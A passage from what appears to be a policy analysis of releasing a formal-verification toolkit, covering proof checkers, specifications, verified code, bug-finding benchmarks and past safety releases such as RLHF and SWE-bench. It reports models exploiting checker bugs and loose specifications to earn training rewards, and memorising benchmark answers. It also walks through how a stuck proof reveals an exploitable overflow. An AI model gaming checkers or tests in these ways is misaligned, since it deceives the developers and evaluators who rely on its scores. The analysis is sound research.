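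The best argument for using a public checker is that outsiders find its faults and everyone gets the fixes. People at several organisations, including OpenAI, reported the Lean bugs of 2026, and OpenAI's competitors now benefit from the fixes. According to Lean's slides of June 2026, its editor software has more than 250,000 installations, and anyone can submit a kernel to an open site. When two kernels give different results for the same proof, at least one has a fault, so comparing kernels can reveal faults that nobody had thought to look for. A lab with a private checker would have to find the faults itself, often using models related to the one it is training.

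Openness also lets a model learn from the checker's source code and public bug reports, which is why Kumar could not rule out that the AI had read about nanoda's bug. A fix protects only those who install it. Lean's August notes distinguish faults that need a malicious program in the same process from faults that survive in an exported proof. The second kind can mislead a user who does not also run an up-to-date external checker. A lab that freezes its software for a training run of several weeks could keep rewarding an exploit after the public version is fixed. To prevent this, it would have to update the checker during the run and recheck the proofs it had already accepted.

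A widely used public kernel is probably safer for training than a secret one, because developers have fixed its known bugs quickly, while a secret kernel's bugs may stay unknown. Few outsiders will have tried to break ARIA's checker at first, so a lab that trained on it early would lack this advantage. If ARIA pays for a second implementation, it could use AI agents to search for proofs on which the two give different verdicts before it encourages anyone to use those verdicts as rewards.

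### Sound specifications are the scarce part

If a release leads labs to replace weak tests with complete specifications and a well-examined checker, it could make cheating in training harder while also speeding training up. The checker's kernel is easier to get right than the specifications. One proof can rule out a whole class of kernel errors for every user, and Lean already has several kernels to compare. Specifications are harder because no single proof can establish that thousands of them match what people meant.

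If a specialist needed 20 minutes to review each specification, the 12,504 in the vericoding benchmark would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. At that rate, the 80 million statements that AlphaProof's translator produced would take nearly 15,000 years. AlphaProof could tolerate many mistranslations, but a model that writes programs for a power grid cannot safely be trained on specifications with that many errors.

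Language models can do some of the reviewing, as Claude did for Tan, and deliberately useless test programs can reveal the worst gaps. People would still have to read a sample and publish how many errors they found. This is a reason for ARIA to prefer a few hundred carefully reviewed tasks to a generator that produces millions. If several labs trained on the same faulty generator, their models could all learn the same cheats.

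Weak specifications are also a reason to publish the tasks. Tan could find those in the vericoding benchmark because its creators had published it, and anyone who trains a model on it later can avoid them. ARIA could help by publishing each task with a plain-language description, the useless programs it has ruled out, and a record of who reviewed the specification. It could also withdraw a task when someone finds a loophole, although labs that had downloaded the old version would need to remove it themselves.

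## Whether better formal reasoning helps defence more than it speeds up AI in general

If ARIA's toolkit made frontier models better at formal reasoning, defenders could prove that more software is free of certain flaws, but attackers could use the same skill to look for flaws. Training on proofs might also make the models better at other work, including AI research. A release that speeds labs up is easier to justify if defenders get most of the benefit and the models improve little at other work.

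### Verified code under attack

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, paid professional attackers to test verified software. Its engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. They verified only some of the software on board. On the helicopter, the verified seL4 kernel kept the flight software apart from less trusted programs, so that an attacker who broke into them could not reach the controls. In a 2015 test, the attackers started with access to part of the helicopter's computer and failed to take over the rest in the six weeks they were given.

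HACMS redesigned the software and verified parts of it, so the test does not show how much of the protection came from the proofs. But it suggests that a small verified core can protect a much larger machine, which matters when verifying all of its software would cost too much.

The HACMS engineers could choose code that suited their proofs, whereas Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used libraries that other people had written for their study, published in October 2026. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests these libraries by fuzzing, in which a small program passes huge numbers of generated inputs to one part of a library, the entry point, and reports any crash. Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into specifications and wrote the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points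 in 123 libraries and apply to inputs under 64 MB. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Fuzzing could never try every input of that size, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

The proofs, which Rocq checked, are about compiled code, the instructions a processor executes, so users do not have to trust the compiler. The code is compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, but most phones and servers use other designs. A proof about the RISC-V version of a library does not cover the version on most phones, although a bug fix in the source code helps every version.

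РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, describes several of the bugs the work exposed. A counter that dropped below its minimum could make a decompression program write outside its memory. An image decoder failed only when the input was about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory was available. Another program could read outside its permitted range after a certain sequence of file operations. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and a logic error that let someone bypass a restriction on loading files. It repaired bugs it had found and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs.

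Anthropic stresses that verified software can still have bugs. Its proofs apply only to single-threaded programs that contain all their own library code and run in a model of Linux. "Does not crash" is also a modest requirement, since a decompression program that always returned an empty file would meet it.

The proofs run to 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), or a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). Even the smaller figure works out to about 750,000 lines per entry point, nearly four times the length of the whole seL4 proof. In practice, people can review only the specifications and the model of the processor and operating system.

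A dispute between two companies shows why the proofs' coverage matters to buyers. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* described five vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified cryptography. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* explains that a proof about its source code is not an unconditional guarantee about the program a customer runs. The customer must also trust the compilers, the system libraries and any unverified code the program uses. Users of an earlier library, HACL*, had more often found bugs in the hand-written C code around the verified part, for instance on kinds of computer that the developers did not test. Working on compiled code, as Anthropic and Theorem did, removes the need to trust the compiler, but the customer must still trust the system libraries and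 any unverified code.

### A lab's own assurance tool

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model wrote a reply, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The tool protects customers and lets outside evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

The Lean proofs show that, under the protocol, an honest provider can always convince the checker (completeness), a dishonest one has practically no chance of doing so (soundness), and the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true (zero knowledge). But the program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified.

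Help Net Security reports figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for a 1,024-token reply is about 18.8 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. The preparatory step takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving a reply takes about 72 times as much work per graphics processor as generating it with standard software, so a provider could not practically prove every reply.

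A provider might be able to afford to prove that a random sample of its replies came from the model it claimed to use. Proving one reply in 1,000 would raise its computing costs by about 7%. If it had secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of a million replies, it would fail to prove about 50 of the 1,000 in the sample. This works only if the provider cannot tell in advance which replies customers will question, and has to keep the data it needs to prove them later.

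FlashProve is an assurance tool that does little for training. It checks who wrote a reply, not how good the reply is, so a lab has no reason to reward a model for passing. Its Lean proofs are new training text, but a small amount compared with Mathlib. Labs do have a reason to reward models for passing the checkers in toolkits like ARIA's, because those checkers test the quality of a model's work.

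### How a failed proof points to an attack

Someone who tries to prove a program correct will often find out why it isn't. Here is an invented fragment of a decompression program:

```c
/* left: bytes of room in the output buffer, an unsigned 32-bit number */
while (left > 0) {
    n = next_length(input);
    copy_next(output, input, n);
    left = left - n;
}
```

A proof that the loop never writes past the end of the buffer must show that n is no greater than `left` before each copy. The code checks only that `left` is above zero, so the proof gets stuck there. If 3 bytes of room remain and the input specifies a copy of 5, the program writes 2 bytes too many. Since `left` cannot be negative, 3 − 5 wraps round to 4,294,967,294, and the loop continues as if it had 4 GB of room. A defender who saw where the proof got stuck would add the missing check and finish the proof, but an attacker would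 use the same information to write an input that triggers the overflow.

Formalising a program can expose bugs even if nobody finishes the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 restate some of the company's software in Lean and other formal notation. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs, including some that depended on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, explain that formalising code forces people and models to spell out their assumptions.

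Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compares this sort of reasoning with other ways of finding flaws. It concerns logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule, or invariant, that it should follow. Such bugs seldom cause a crash, so fuzzing tends to miss them. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs made public between 2016 and 2026, in the SQLite database and three libraries for images and compression. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty source code without the later fix. They counted a bug as found if the model submitted an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently. The model had three runs at each bug and up to 1,000 inputs per run.

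The researchers gave the model only the code in half of the trials, and also told it the invariant in the other half. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* gives the results.

| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a language model's help | 0 | 1 |
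| Symbolic execution led by a language model | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

In an informal correctness proof, the model argues that the code respects the invariant, but no proof assistant checks the argument. Symbolic execution runs a program on algebraic symbols instead of particular values. With only 21 bugs, the differences between 11 and 8 and between 20 and 21 could easily be due to chance. The effect of the invariant is much larger than either difference.

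A published specification is useful to an attacker. If ARIA publishes a verified firewall with a precise account of the network rules it obeys, someone could ask a model whether other firewalls break the same rules. The danger is somewhat smaller than the benchmark suggests, because the researchers knew each bug and supplied the invariant it violated. A real specification might contain hundreds of rules, most of which the other firewall follows. Attackers can also read many of the rules in existing technical standards. But a formal version is more precise, and a publisher should expect attackers to use it on unverified products.

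Withholding a proof checker would do little to stop attackers, since neither of the successful methods needed one. In a test of nine models doing code review without the invariant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain some of this, since Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, even without the code. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, the three models' scores still rose from none to one to five. Anthropic's general models have become much better at finding logic bugs, and an attacker with a comparable model gets the same benefit.

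The researchers also found undisclosed flaws. Code review revealed one in Caliptra, a component that chips use to decide which firmware to trust, and another that could give a macOS user full control of the machine. Using informal proofs, the researchers found several dozen issues in the Rust compiler and more than 100 bugs in Linux's eBPF verifier, which decides whether a program is safe to run inside the operating system's kernel.

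A checker may still help to find bugs that informal reasoning misses. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that proofs in Rocq found such bugs in the company's own blockchain software. One proof concerned the rule that any transaction the network accepts must be able to pay its fees. This is a company's account of its own work, not a controlled comparison, but it points to a case where formal tools could help a patient attacker find bugs they would otherwise miss.

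Errors harm attackers less than defenders. If an AI model misreads the code and reports a flaw that isn't there, the attacker runs the input, sees nothing happen and tries another. A defender who proves a theorem about a misread program may wrongly believe that the real program is safe. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which formal models of real systems scored almost 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. In another example, a translator had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). It restricted x to whole numbers, for which 3ˣ never equals 5, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code with a program whose rules people have checked, or at least running the formal model and the real software on the same inputs and comparing the results.

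### A proof protects only the code that people run

Finding a flaw helps an attacker at once, but a defender still has to confirm it, fix it and get users to install the fix. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for defenders, has run into this problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public records in November 2026, seven months after the project began. He counted 5,276 findings as real and distinct, of which 217, or about 4%, had a public fix. Some fixes may be missing from the ledger. These counts are not comparable with the partner survey that CNA reported.

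Human review is part of the bottleneck. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool cURL, received 45 reports through the project. He analysed 34 and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity.

Anthropic had seen the same difficulty in earlier work. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent guess what popular Python packages should do and then test its guesses on many generated inputs. The agent produced 984 bug reports. Of the 50 that the researchers checked, 56% described real bugs and 32% described bugs worth reporting. Among the top-scoring reports, those shares were 86% and 81%. A person still had to check the reports. For example, the agent reported that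 a date library sometimes put Easter on a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers said this was the intended behaviour under a different calendar.

Better formal reasoning could relieve this bottleneck more than better bug-finding would. A maintainer has less to review in a repair with a machine-checked proof than in a description of a suspected flaw. The maintainer must still agree with the specification, but can read it once and use it to judge later repairs. Claude's repairs in the Theorem project took roughly this form.

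Even finished verified software often attracts few users. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified program for encrypted connections. Its developers spent ten years on it, but most of the world still uses OpenSSL, partly because switching would mean rewriting applications. The verified compiler CompCert can produce slower programs than its competitors, and the verified operating system kernel seL4 seems confined to a few safety-critical uses. Verified software also takes more work to maintain, because each new feature needs a new proof. Coding style was an obstacle when Firefox adopted the verified cryptography library HACL*.

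Proving properties of libraries that people already use avoids most of these problems, because nobody has to switch. ARIA's plan to fund work on important existing software is therefore more likely to protect people quickly than a new firewall, which would need buyers however good its proofs were.

### Whether practice at proofs improves other abilities

The direct way to measure whether skill at formal proof transfers to other tasks is to train one copy of a model on formal proofs and another on ordinary problems, then compare them in informal mathematics, programming and research. Few published studies seem to have done this, and there is apparently no reliable estimate of the effect in either direction.

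The existing training reports were not designed to answer the question. NVIDIA and Meituan trained models on proofs together with other subjects, so their results do not isolate the effect of the proofs. Leanstral 1.5 went from mathematics to finding software bugs, but it did both in Lean, so its results are weak evidence about work outside formal reasoning.

There is more evidence that general ability helps with formal work. Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem with a general-purpose model, and the Galois researcher got more help from Claude Code than from specialised provers. If general progress drives formal skill, the two will rise together even when training on proofs doesn't improve other abilities, and a critic could easily conclude that better formal reasoning caused the general progress.

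Progress in mathematics does not automatically produce the same progress in software. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it to prove mathematical results. If a model needs dedicated tasks to extend its skill even from theorems to programs, training it to verify programs seems less likely to make it much better at, say, designing experiments. This is only suggestive, since the difficulty may come from a shortage of specifications rather than from the model.

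A good experiment would have to be large. If both copies answered about 60% of questions correctly, researchers would need roughly 9,400 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 percentage points. Giving both copies the same questions would reduce that number. But the outcome of training also depends on chance, so researchers should repeat the training of each copy several times. ARIA would learn almost nothing from a study that used a 15-question competition and found no difference.

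A lab that adds proof tasks to its training usually leaves out something else, because computing time is limited. If the proof tasks replaced coding tasks that would have improved general ability more, ARIA's release could make the lab's model better at verification and slightly worse at other things. Comparing the model only with an untrained copy would hide this.

Even without any transfer, labs could speed up their research by using the toolkit to supervise more agents. One reason to think so is Keles's long-held view that people's ability to verify AI's work limits how much leverage they get from it.

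Defenders may value proofs more than AI researchers do, because attackers look for exactly the inputs that tests miss and proofs cover. A program that fails on one input in a trillion can still let an attacker into a hospital's systems. The data in an ordinary experiment isn't chosen to trigger bugs, and a researcher who finds one can usually fix it and run the experiment again, so tests are often good enough. Proofs would be more useful to a lab for the software that runs its computing clusters or confines its agents, where failures are expensive or dangerous and better software also improves safety.

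### Cost, adoption and a head start

The cost of a proof determines how much software defenders can protect. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that the effort grows with the square of a program's size:

effort = P × (n / L)²

P is the effort that a reference project took, L is its length in lines and n is the length of the new program. With seL4 as the reference, at 20 person-years for about 10,000 lines, a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years. Assuming a specialist costs $200,000 a year, the cost rises from $400 a line for seL4 to $4,000 a line for the larger program. AI that made the work ten times faster would bring it back to $400 a line. Linux, with about 40 million lines, would take 128 million person-years even on an optimistic estimate that uses 8 person-years for seL4.

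On these assumptions, projects well below 500,000 lines are realistic targets for the next few years. The estimate is based mainly on one system, covers proofs that a program does everything it should, and leaves out the cost of writing specifications. Anthropic and Theorem proved a much narrower property for 123 libraries, so defenders may get more protection for their money by ruling out crashes in many programs than by proving one program fully correct. Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of earlier proofs to reduce costs further.

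Conventional automation also helps defence. In a contest to verify Rust's standard library, volunteers wrote specifications by hand until progress levelled off around October 2025, with most of the library still uncovered. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that an Amazon tool then generated 16,748 proof harnesses, small programs that set up a function for checking. A harness doesn't guarantee that the check will succeed or cover everything that matters. Still, publishing a tool like this saves defenders work and gives a frontier lab relatively little that it couldn't build itself.

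Funding proofs will not be enough if the work goes to software that few people use, or if nobody checks what the proofs mean. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* suggests a bootcamp to teach newcomers to tell valuable assurance from "proofslop". It also proposes a competition in hardening software, with a benchmark-style leaderboard to attract AI labs. That would steer labs towards defence, but it would also give them another reason to train on proof tasks. The organisers could tie labs' scores to adoption by rewarding repairs that maintainers accept.

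Timing matters most for material that helps both sides, such as a precise specification of a widely used protocol. Suppose a verified program replaces an unsafe one on 2% of machines each week. If defenders start 26 weeks before attackers can exploit the flaw, about half the machines are safe when the attacks begin. If only 0.2% of machines switch each week, the same head start protects about 5%. Early access for maintainers, on terms like those of Anthropic's vetted programmes, therefore helps much more when they have a plan for getting repairs installed.

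Defenders' head start may already be short. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team warns that GLM-5.3, a model released without meaningful safeguards, is strong at building complete cyberattacks on its own. If a specification exposes flaws in existing products, ARIA could still give the maintainers a few months to fix them, then publish the specification on a fixed date.

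## What happened when other safety research tools were published

Most of ARIA's toolkit does not exist yet, so nobody can observe the effects of releasing it. But AI safety researchers have already published training methods, labelled data, findings about models' internals, and benchmarks, and security researchers have been publishing attack software and automatic bug finders for more than 20 years. For each release, it helps to ask what the publisher gave away and why, who used it and for what, and whether the same thing would have happened without the release, although there is very little data on the last question.

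### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of a safety method that also made AI products better. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). In their experiments, people compared two short clips of an AI system's behaviour, for example in an Atari game, and chose the better one. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the system trained on its predictions. The paper estimates that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

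Christiano explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 essay. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI with people's wishes was to train it on their evaluations of what it does. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to considered this too expensive to be practical, so they had little interest in the problems it would run into later, such as people misjudging answers they can't follow. He wanted to get the basic method working so that others would take up these harder problems. OpenAI's researchers completed their first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and colleagues later turned the work into products. By 2023, RLHF was a key part of training GPT-4 and Claude.

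Christiano argued that RLHF had sped up AI only slightly. He wrote that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that the more commercially valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone else would have developed it. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate what models could do, and that progress would have been more abrupt when they found out.

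Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, disagreed in the comments. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier, and Habryka thought it had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He gave RLHF at least half the credit. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had spread because it was free, easy to use, and built on a model much better than the public had realised. He estimated that without its release, powerful AI would come one to four weeks later. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, four to eight times as long.

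Christiano and Habryka had two rough comparisons to draw on. The first was between two models that OpenAI had offered developers: text-davinci-002, trained to imitate highly rated answers, and its successor text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen tests that suggested a real but modest improvement, though OpenAI may also have changed the training data. The second was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some of its early users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka inferred that a chatbot needed RLHF to be commercially viable. Christiano thought that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not.

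Habryka also complained that people had defended the research in two incompatible ways, saying both that RLHF would have happened anyway and that their own work on it made a difference. Another commenter argued that if RLHF was inevitable, developing it early had achieved nothing, and if it wasn't, the work had done harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it is inevitable, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefit. Similarly, if formal reasoning will arrive by default, as Dalrymple expects, a release can bring it forward by only a few weeks or months, which limits both the harm from speeding up labs and the benefit of having better provers sooner.

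The 2017 release also differed from ARIA's in that its main content was a new training method, which any competent team could implement from the paper. ARIA has no comparable method to reveal, because labs already know how to train on a checker's verdicts.

### PRM800K and the value of ready-made labels

A closer parallel is PRM800K, a set of human judgements on mathematical reasoning that OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). The paper tests process supervision, in which a trainer scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, so a model gets no credit for reaching the right answer through bad reasoning. OpenAI argued that this method was safer, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, and that it produced more reliable solutions. The company published the data to encourage alignment research.

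OpenAI's labellers marked 1,085,590 steps in 101,599 solutions. After the company removed quality-control labels and unfinished work, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained. It hired only labellers who agreed with its own reference labels at least 75% of the time. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) explains that OpenAI also chose the solutions carefully. For most of the project, a model wrote several solutions to each problem, the current version of the scoring model ranked them, and people labelled the wrong solutions that ranked highest. The scoring model would wrongly accept these solutions, so correcting them improves it the most.

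A scorer trained on such labels is called a process reward model. A developer can use it to choose the best of many answers or to reward a model in training, and both uses make the model better at mathematics. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose weighing safety gains against capability gains, but PRM800K is hard to grade this way because the same labels were meant to produce both.

Other researchers soon found ways to do without the human labels. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), they first automated the labelling, for example by having a model finish a solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reached the right answer. They then extended the method to AI agents, and by 2026 they were using formal verification tools to train the models that judge steps. A proof checker can now do part of the work that OpenAI hired people to do. The paper also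 points out that process reward models have a lasting weakness, because they are trained judges that a model can learn to fool. RLVR avoids this problem for final answers by using a program to check them.

OpenAI had the PRM800K labels before anyone else, so publishing them could only speed up other developers. At half a minute per label, the full set would take roughly 9,000 hours and cost about $360,000 at $40 an hour. Sixty people working 30 hours a week could finish in five weeks, though recruiting them and building the software would take longer. A frontier lab could probably have produced similar data within a few months, but a university group might never have found the money. No published study appears to compare a lab's progress with and without PRM800K, or to measure whether it made any deployed model safer.

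The release also gave other developers a benchmark, MATH-500, an outcome that had little to do with process supervision and would have been hard to predict. The labels cover 12,000 of the 12,500 problems in MATH, a public collection of competition questions. OpenAI had moved most of the collection's test questions into its training set and kept 500 for testing. Other developers adopted those 500 and for a time reported their scores on them whenever they announced a new reasoning model.

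### Interpretability and the hungry hippos

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs. Safety researchers hope to use it to detect when a model is deceiving its users. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever came after it. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later says "Ada", an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely. The researchers argued that this mechanism explains much of a model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

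Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used this finding to design a faster kind of language model (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022). Ordinary language models use attention, which compares every word with every other word, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computing. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text so far, but they were worse at language. To find out why, the researchers tested these models on two small puzzles related to induction heads. In the associative recall puzzle, the model is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by another "a", and has to answer "2".

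Existing state space models did badly on the puzzles, so Fu and colleagues designed a layer, H3, with the two abilities needed to solve them. One part stores recent words, and another multiplies signals together so the model can compare words in different places. The last column of this table gives perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better).

| Model | Induction puzzle | Associative recall | Perplexity |
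|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Ordinary attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 nearly matched ordinary attention, and beat it when given two attention layers. But the older Gated State Spaces design also beat ordinary attention when given two attention layers. Mixing the two kinds of layer gained 0.8 points, and H3 added only 0.2 to that. At this small scale, then, most of the advantage over ordinary attention didn't depend on the interpretability findings. The findings made much more difference to the version without attention.

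In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) took the approach further by choosing test puzzles "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched an ordinary model's perplexity on a standard text collection with 20% less training computation. On 64,000-token sequences, it ran 100 times as fast as a well-optimised version of attention.

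Safety researchers were already arguing about whether to publish interpretability work when H3 gave them a real example. One group proposed deciding case by case and showing risky findings to a few trusted people first. *Interpretability externalities case study* drew a long discussion of H3 and Hyena on LessWrong in 2023. One participant argued that interpretability was harmful on balance because improving AI is easier than aligning it and many more people are trying to improve it, so they will get more out of any published finding. Another replied that if there are many easy ways to improve AI, one more adds little, whereas a single workable approach to a hard problem could be worth a great deal. By the same reasoning, a verification toolkit would add little to labs' work in mathematics but could help a lot of people in subjects with few tools, such as power grids.

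Lawrence Chan, who had helped to start the debate, commented that interpretability had inspired other designs before H3 but that, as far as he knew, none of them had contributed to the best models. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2023, because Mamba, a later state space design that builds partly on H3, has gone into commercial models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family, which combines Mamba layers with attention. The influence of induction heads on those models is indirect and probably small, but it took a few years to become visible, so an early judgment that a release was harmless may turn out to be wrong.

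Some people count such effects as a success. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field partly by arguing that close study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements" in models. A critic of acceleration would cite the same improvements as a reason not to publish.

Another concern in the debate was that developers can train models to pass a published deception test, and the models may then deceive in ways the test misses. The publication proposal called for keeping some tests in reserve for this reason. With a verification toolkit, the equivalent risk is that models learn the gaps in published specifications.

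### SWE-bench Verified, from safety test to leaderboard

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified to measure how well models can do software engineering without help. It treated that ability as a warning sign under its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it decides how dangerous a model is. The company tracked the ability with SWE-bench, an academic benchmark from 2023. Each task comes from a problem that was reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a repair that passes hidden tests.

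Many of the tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of them. Three people checked each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks, mostly because the tests could reject correct solutions or the task description left out something the tests required. OpenAI published 500 of the remainder. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original benchmark, so the original had made the model look less capable than it was. Such an error is serious because it could keep a company from noticing a dangerous ability in time.

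Scores on the benchmark then became standard in announcements of new models. Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, although all 138 had passed the 2024 review. More than a third of the audited tasks had tests that required details a solver could not know. One task's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentioned.

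That comes to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them honestly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

A model can still pass an unfair test if it remembers the answer. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task, and all three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the report for some tasks. While working on a task that required a parameter called `edit_only`, GPT-5.2 recalled that the Django web framework had introduced it in version 4.1. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

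Publishing the benchmark probably caused only part of this. The repairs had been public on GitHub for years, and labs train on GitHub code whether or not someone builds a benchmark from it. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models had probably seen some of the material. The benchmark gave people a reason to care about these 500 repairs in particular, and it led to a lot of online discussion about them. It also showed developers a method they could repeat with other projects. Anyone can take a fixed problem, hide the repair, and use the tests to reward a model in training. It is hard to say how much this sped anything up, since the original SWE-bench had already published the method.

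Besides the leaks, SWE-bench Verified had faulty tasks, even though each task was reviewed three times. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks scores on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed". Epoch AI had already left out 16 of the 500 tasks because it could not validate them on its own computers. The replacement that OpenAI recommended in February, SWE-Bench Pro, has the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

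These tests were mostly too strict, whereas the Dafny specifications that Tan's model exploited were too loose. Training with overly strict tests penalises good programs and favours a model that has memorised the expected names. ARIA's tasks could have this fault too, if a specification for a grid controller required one particular way of balancing supply and so ruled out equally safe controllers that used another.

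OpenAI advises anyone who publishes a benchmark to protect the files with a password or a canary string. It also wants more privately written tests.

### FrontierMath and unequal access

FrontierMath caused a different problem, because OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of it. Epoch AI built it to test the best models on very hard mathematics, and from the start published only a few examples, to keep the rest out of training data. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and can see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers.

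Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a record FrontierMath score, in December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. A Fortune newsletter by Meyer (2025) quoted critics' description of OpenAI's conduct in its headline, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

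OpenAI had a verbal agreement with Epoch AI not to train on the problems, according to a statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and OpenAI said that it had not used the data to guide the development of o3. It also had little time to use the problems between their creation and the announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who believed OpenAI's score was accurate but could not vouch for it until he had tested the model on a set of 50 problems whose solutions the company had never seen. That set was not yet finished.

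There is no public evidence that OpenAI misused its access. But a lab can learn from a private problem set without training on it, for instance by checking which of several methods scores best, and a competitor without access can't. Restricting the release therefore helped one frontier lab more than the others, and outsiders had to rely on an unwritten promise.

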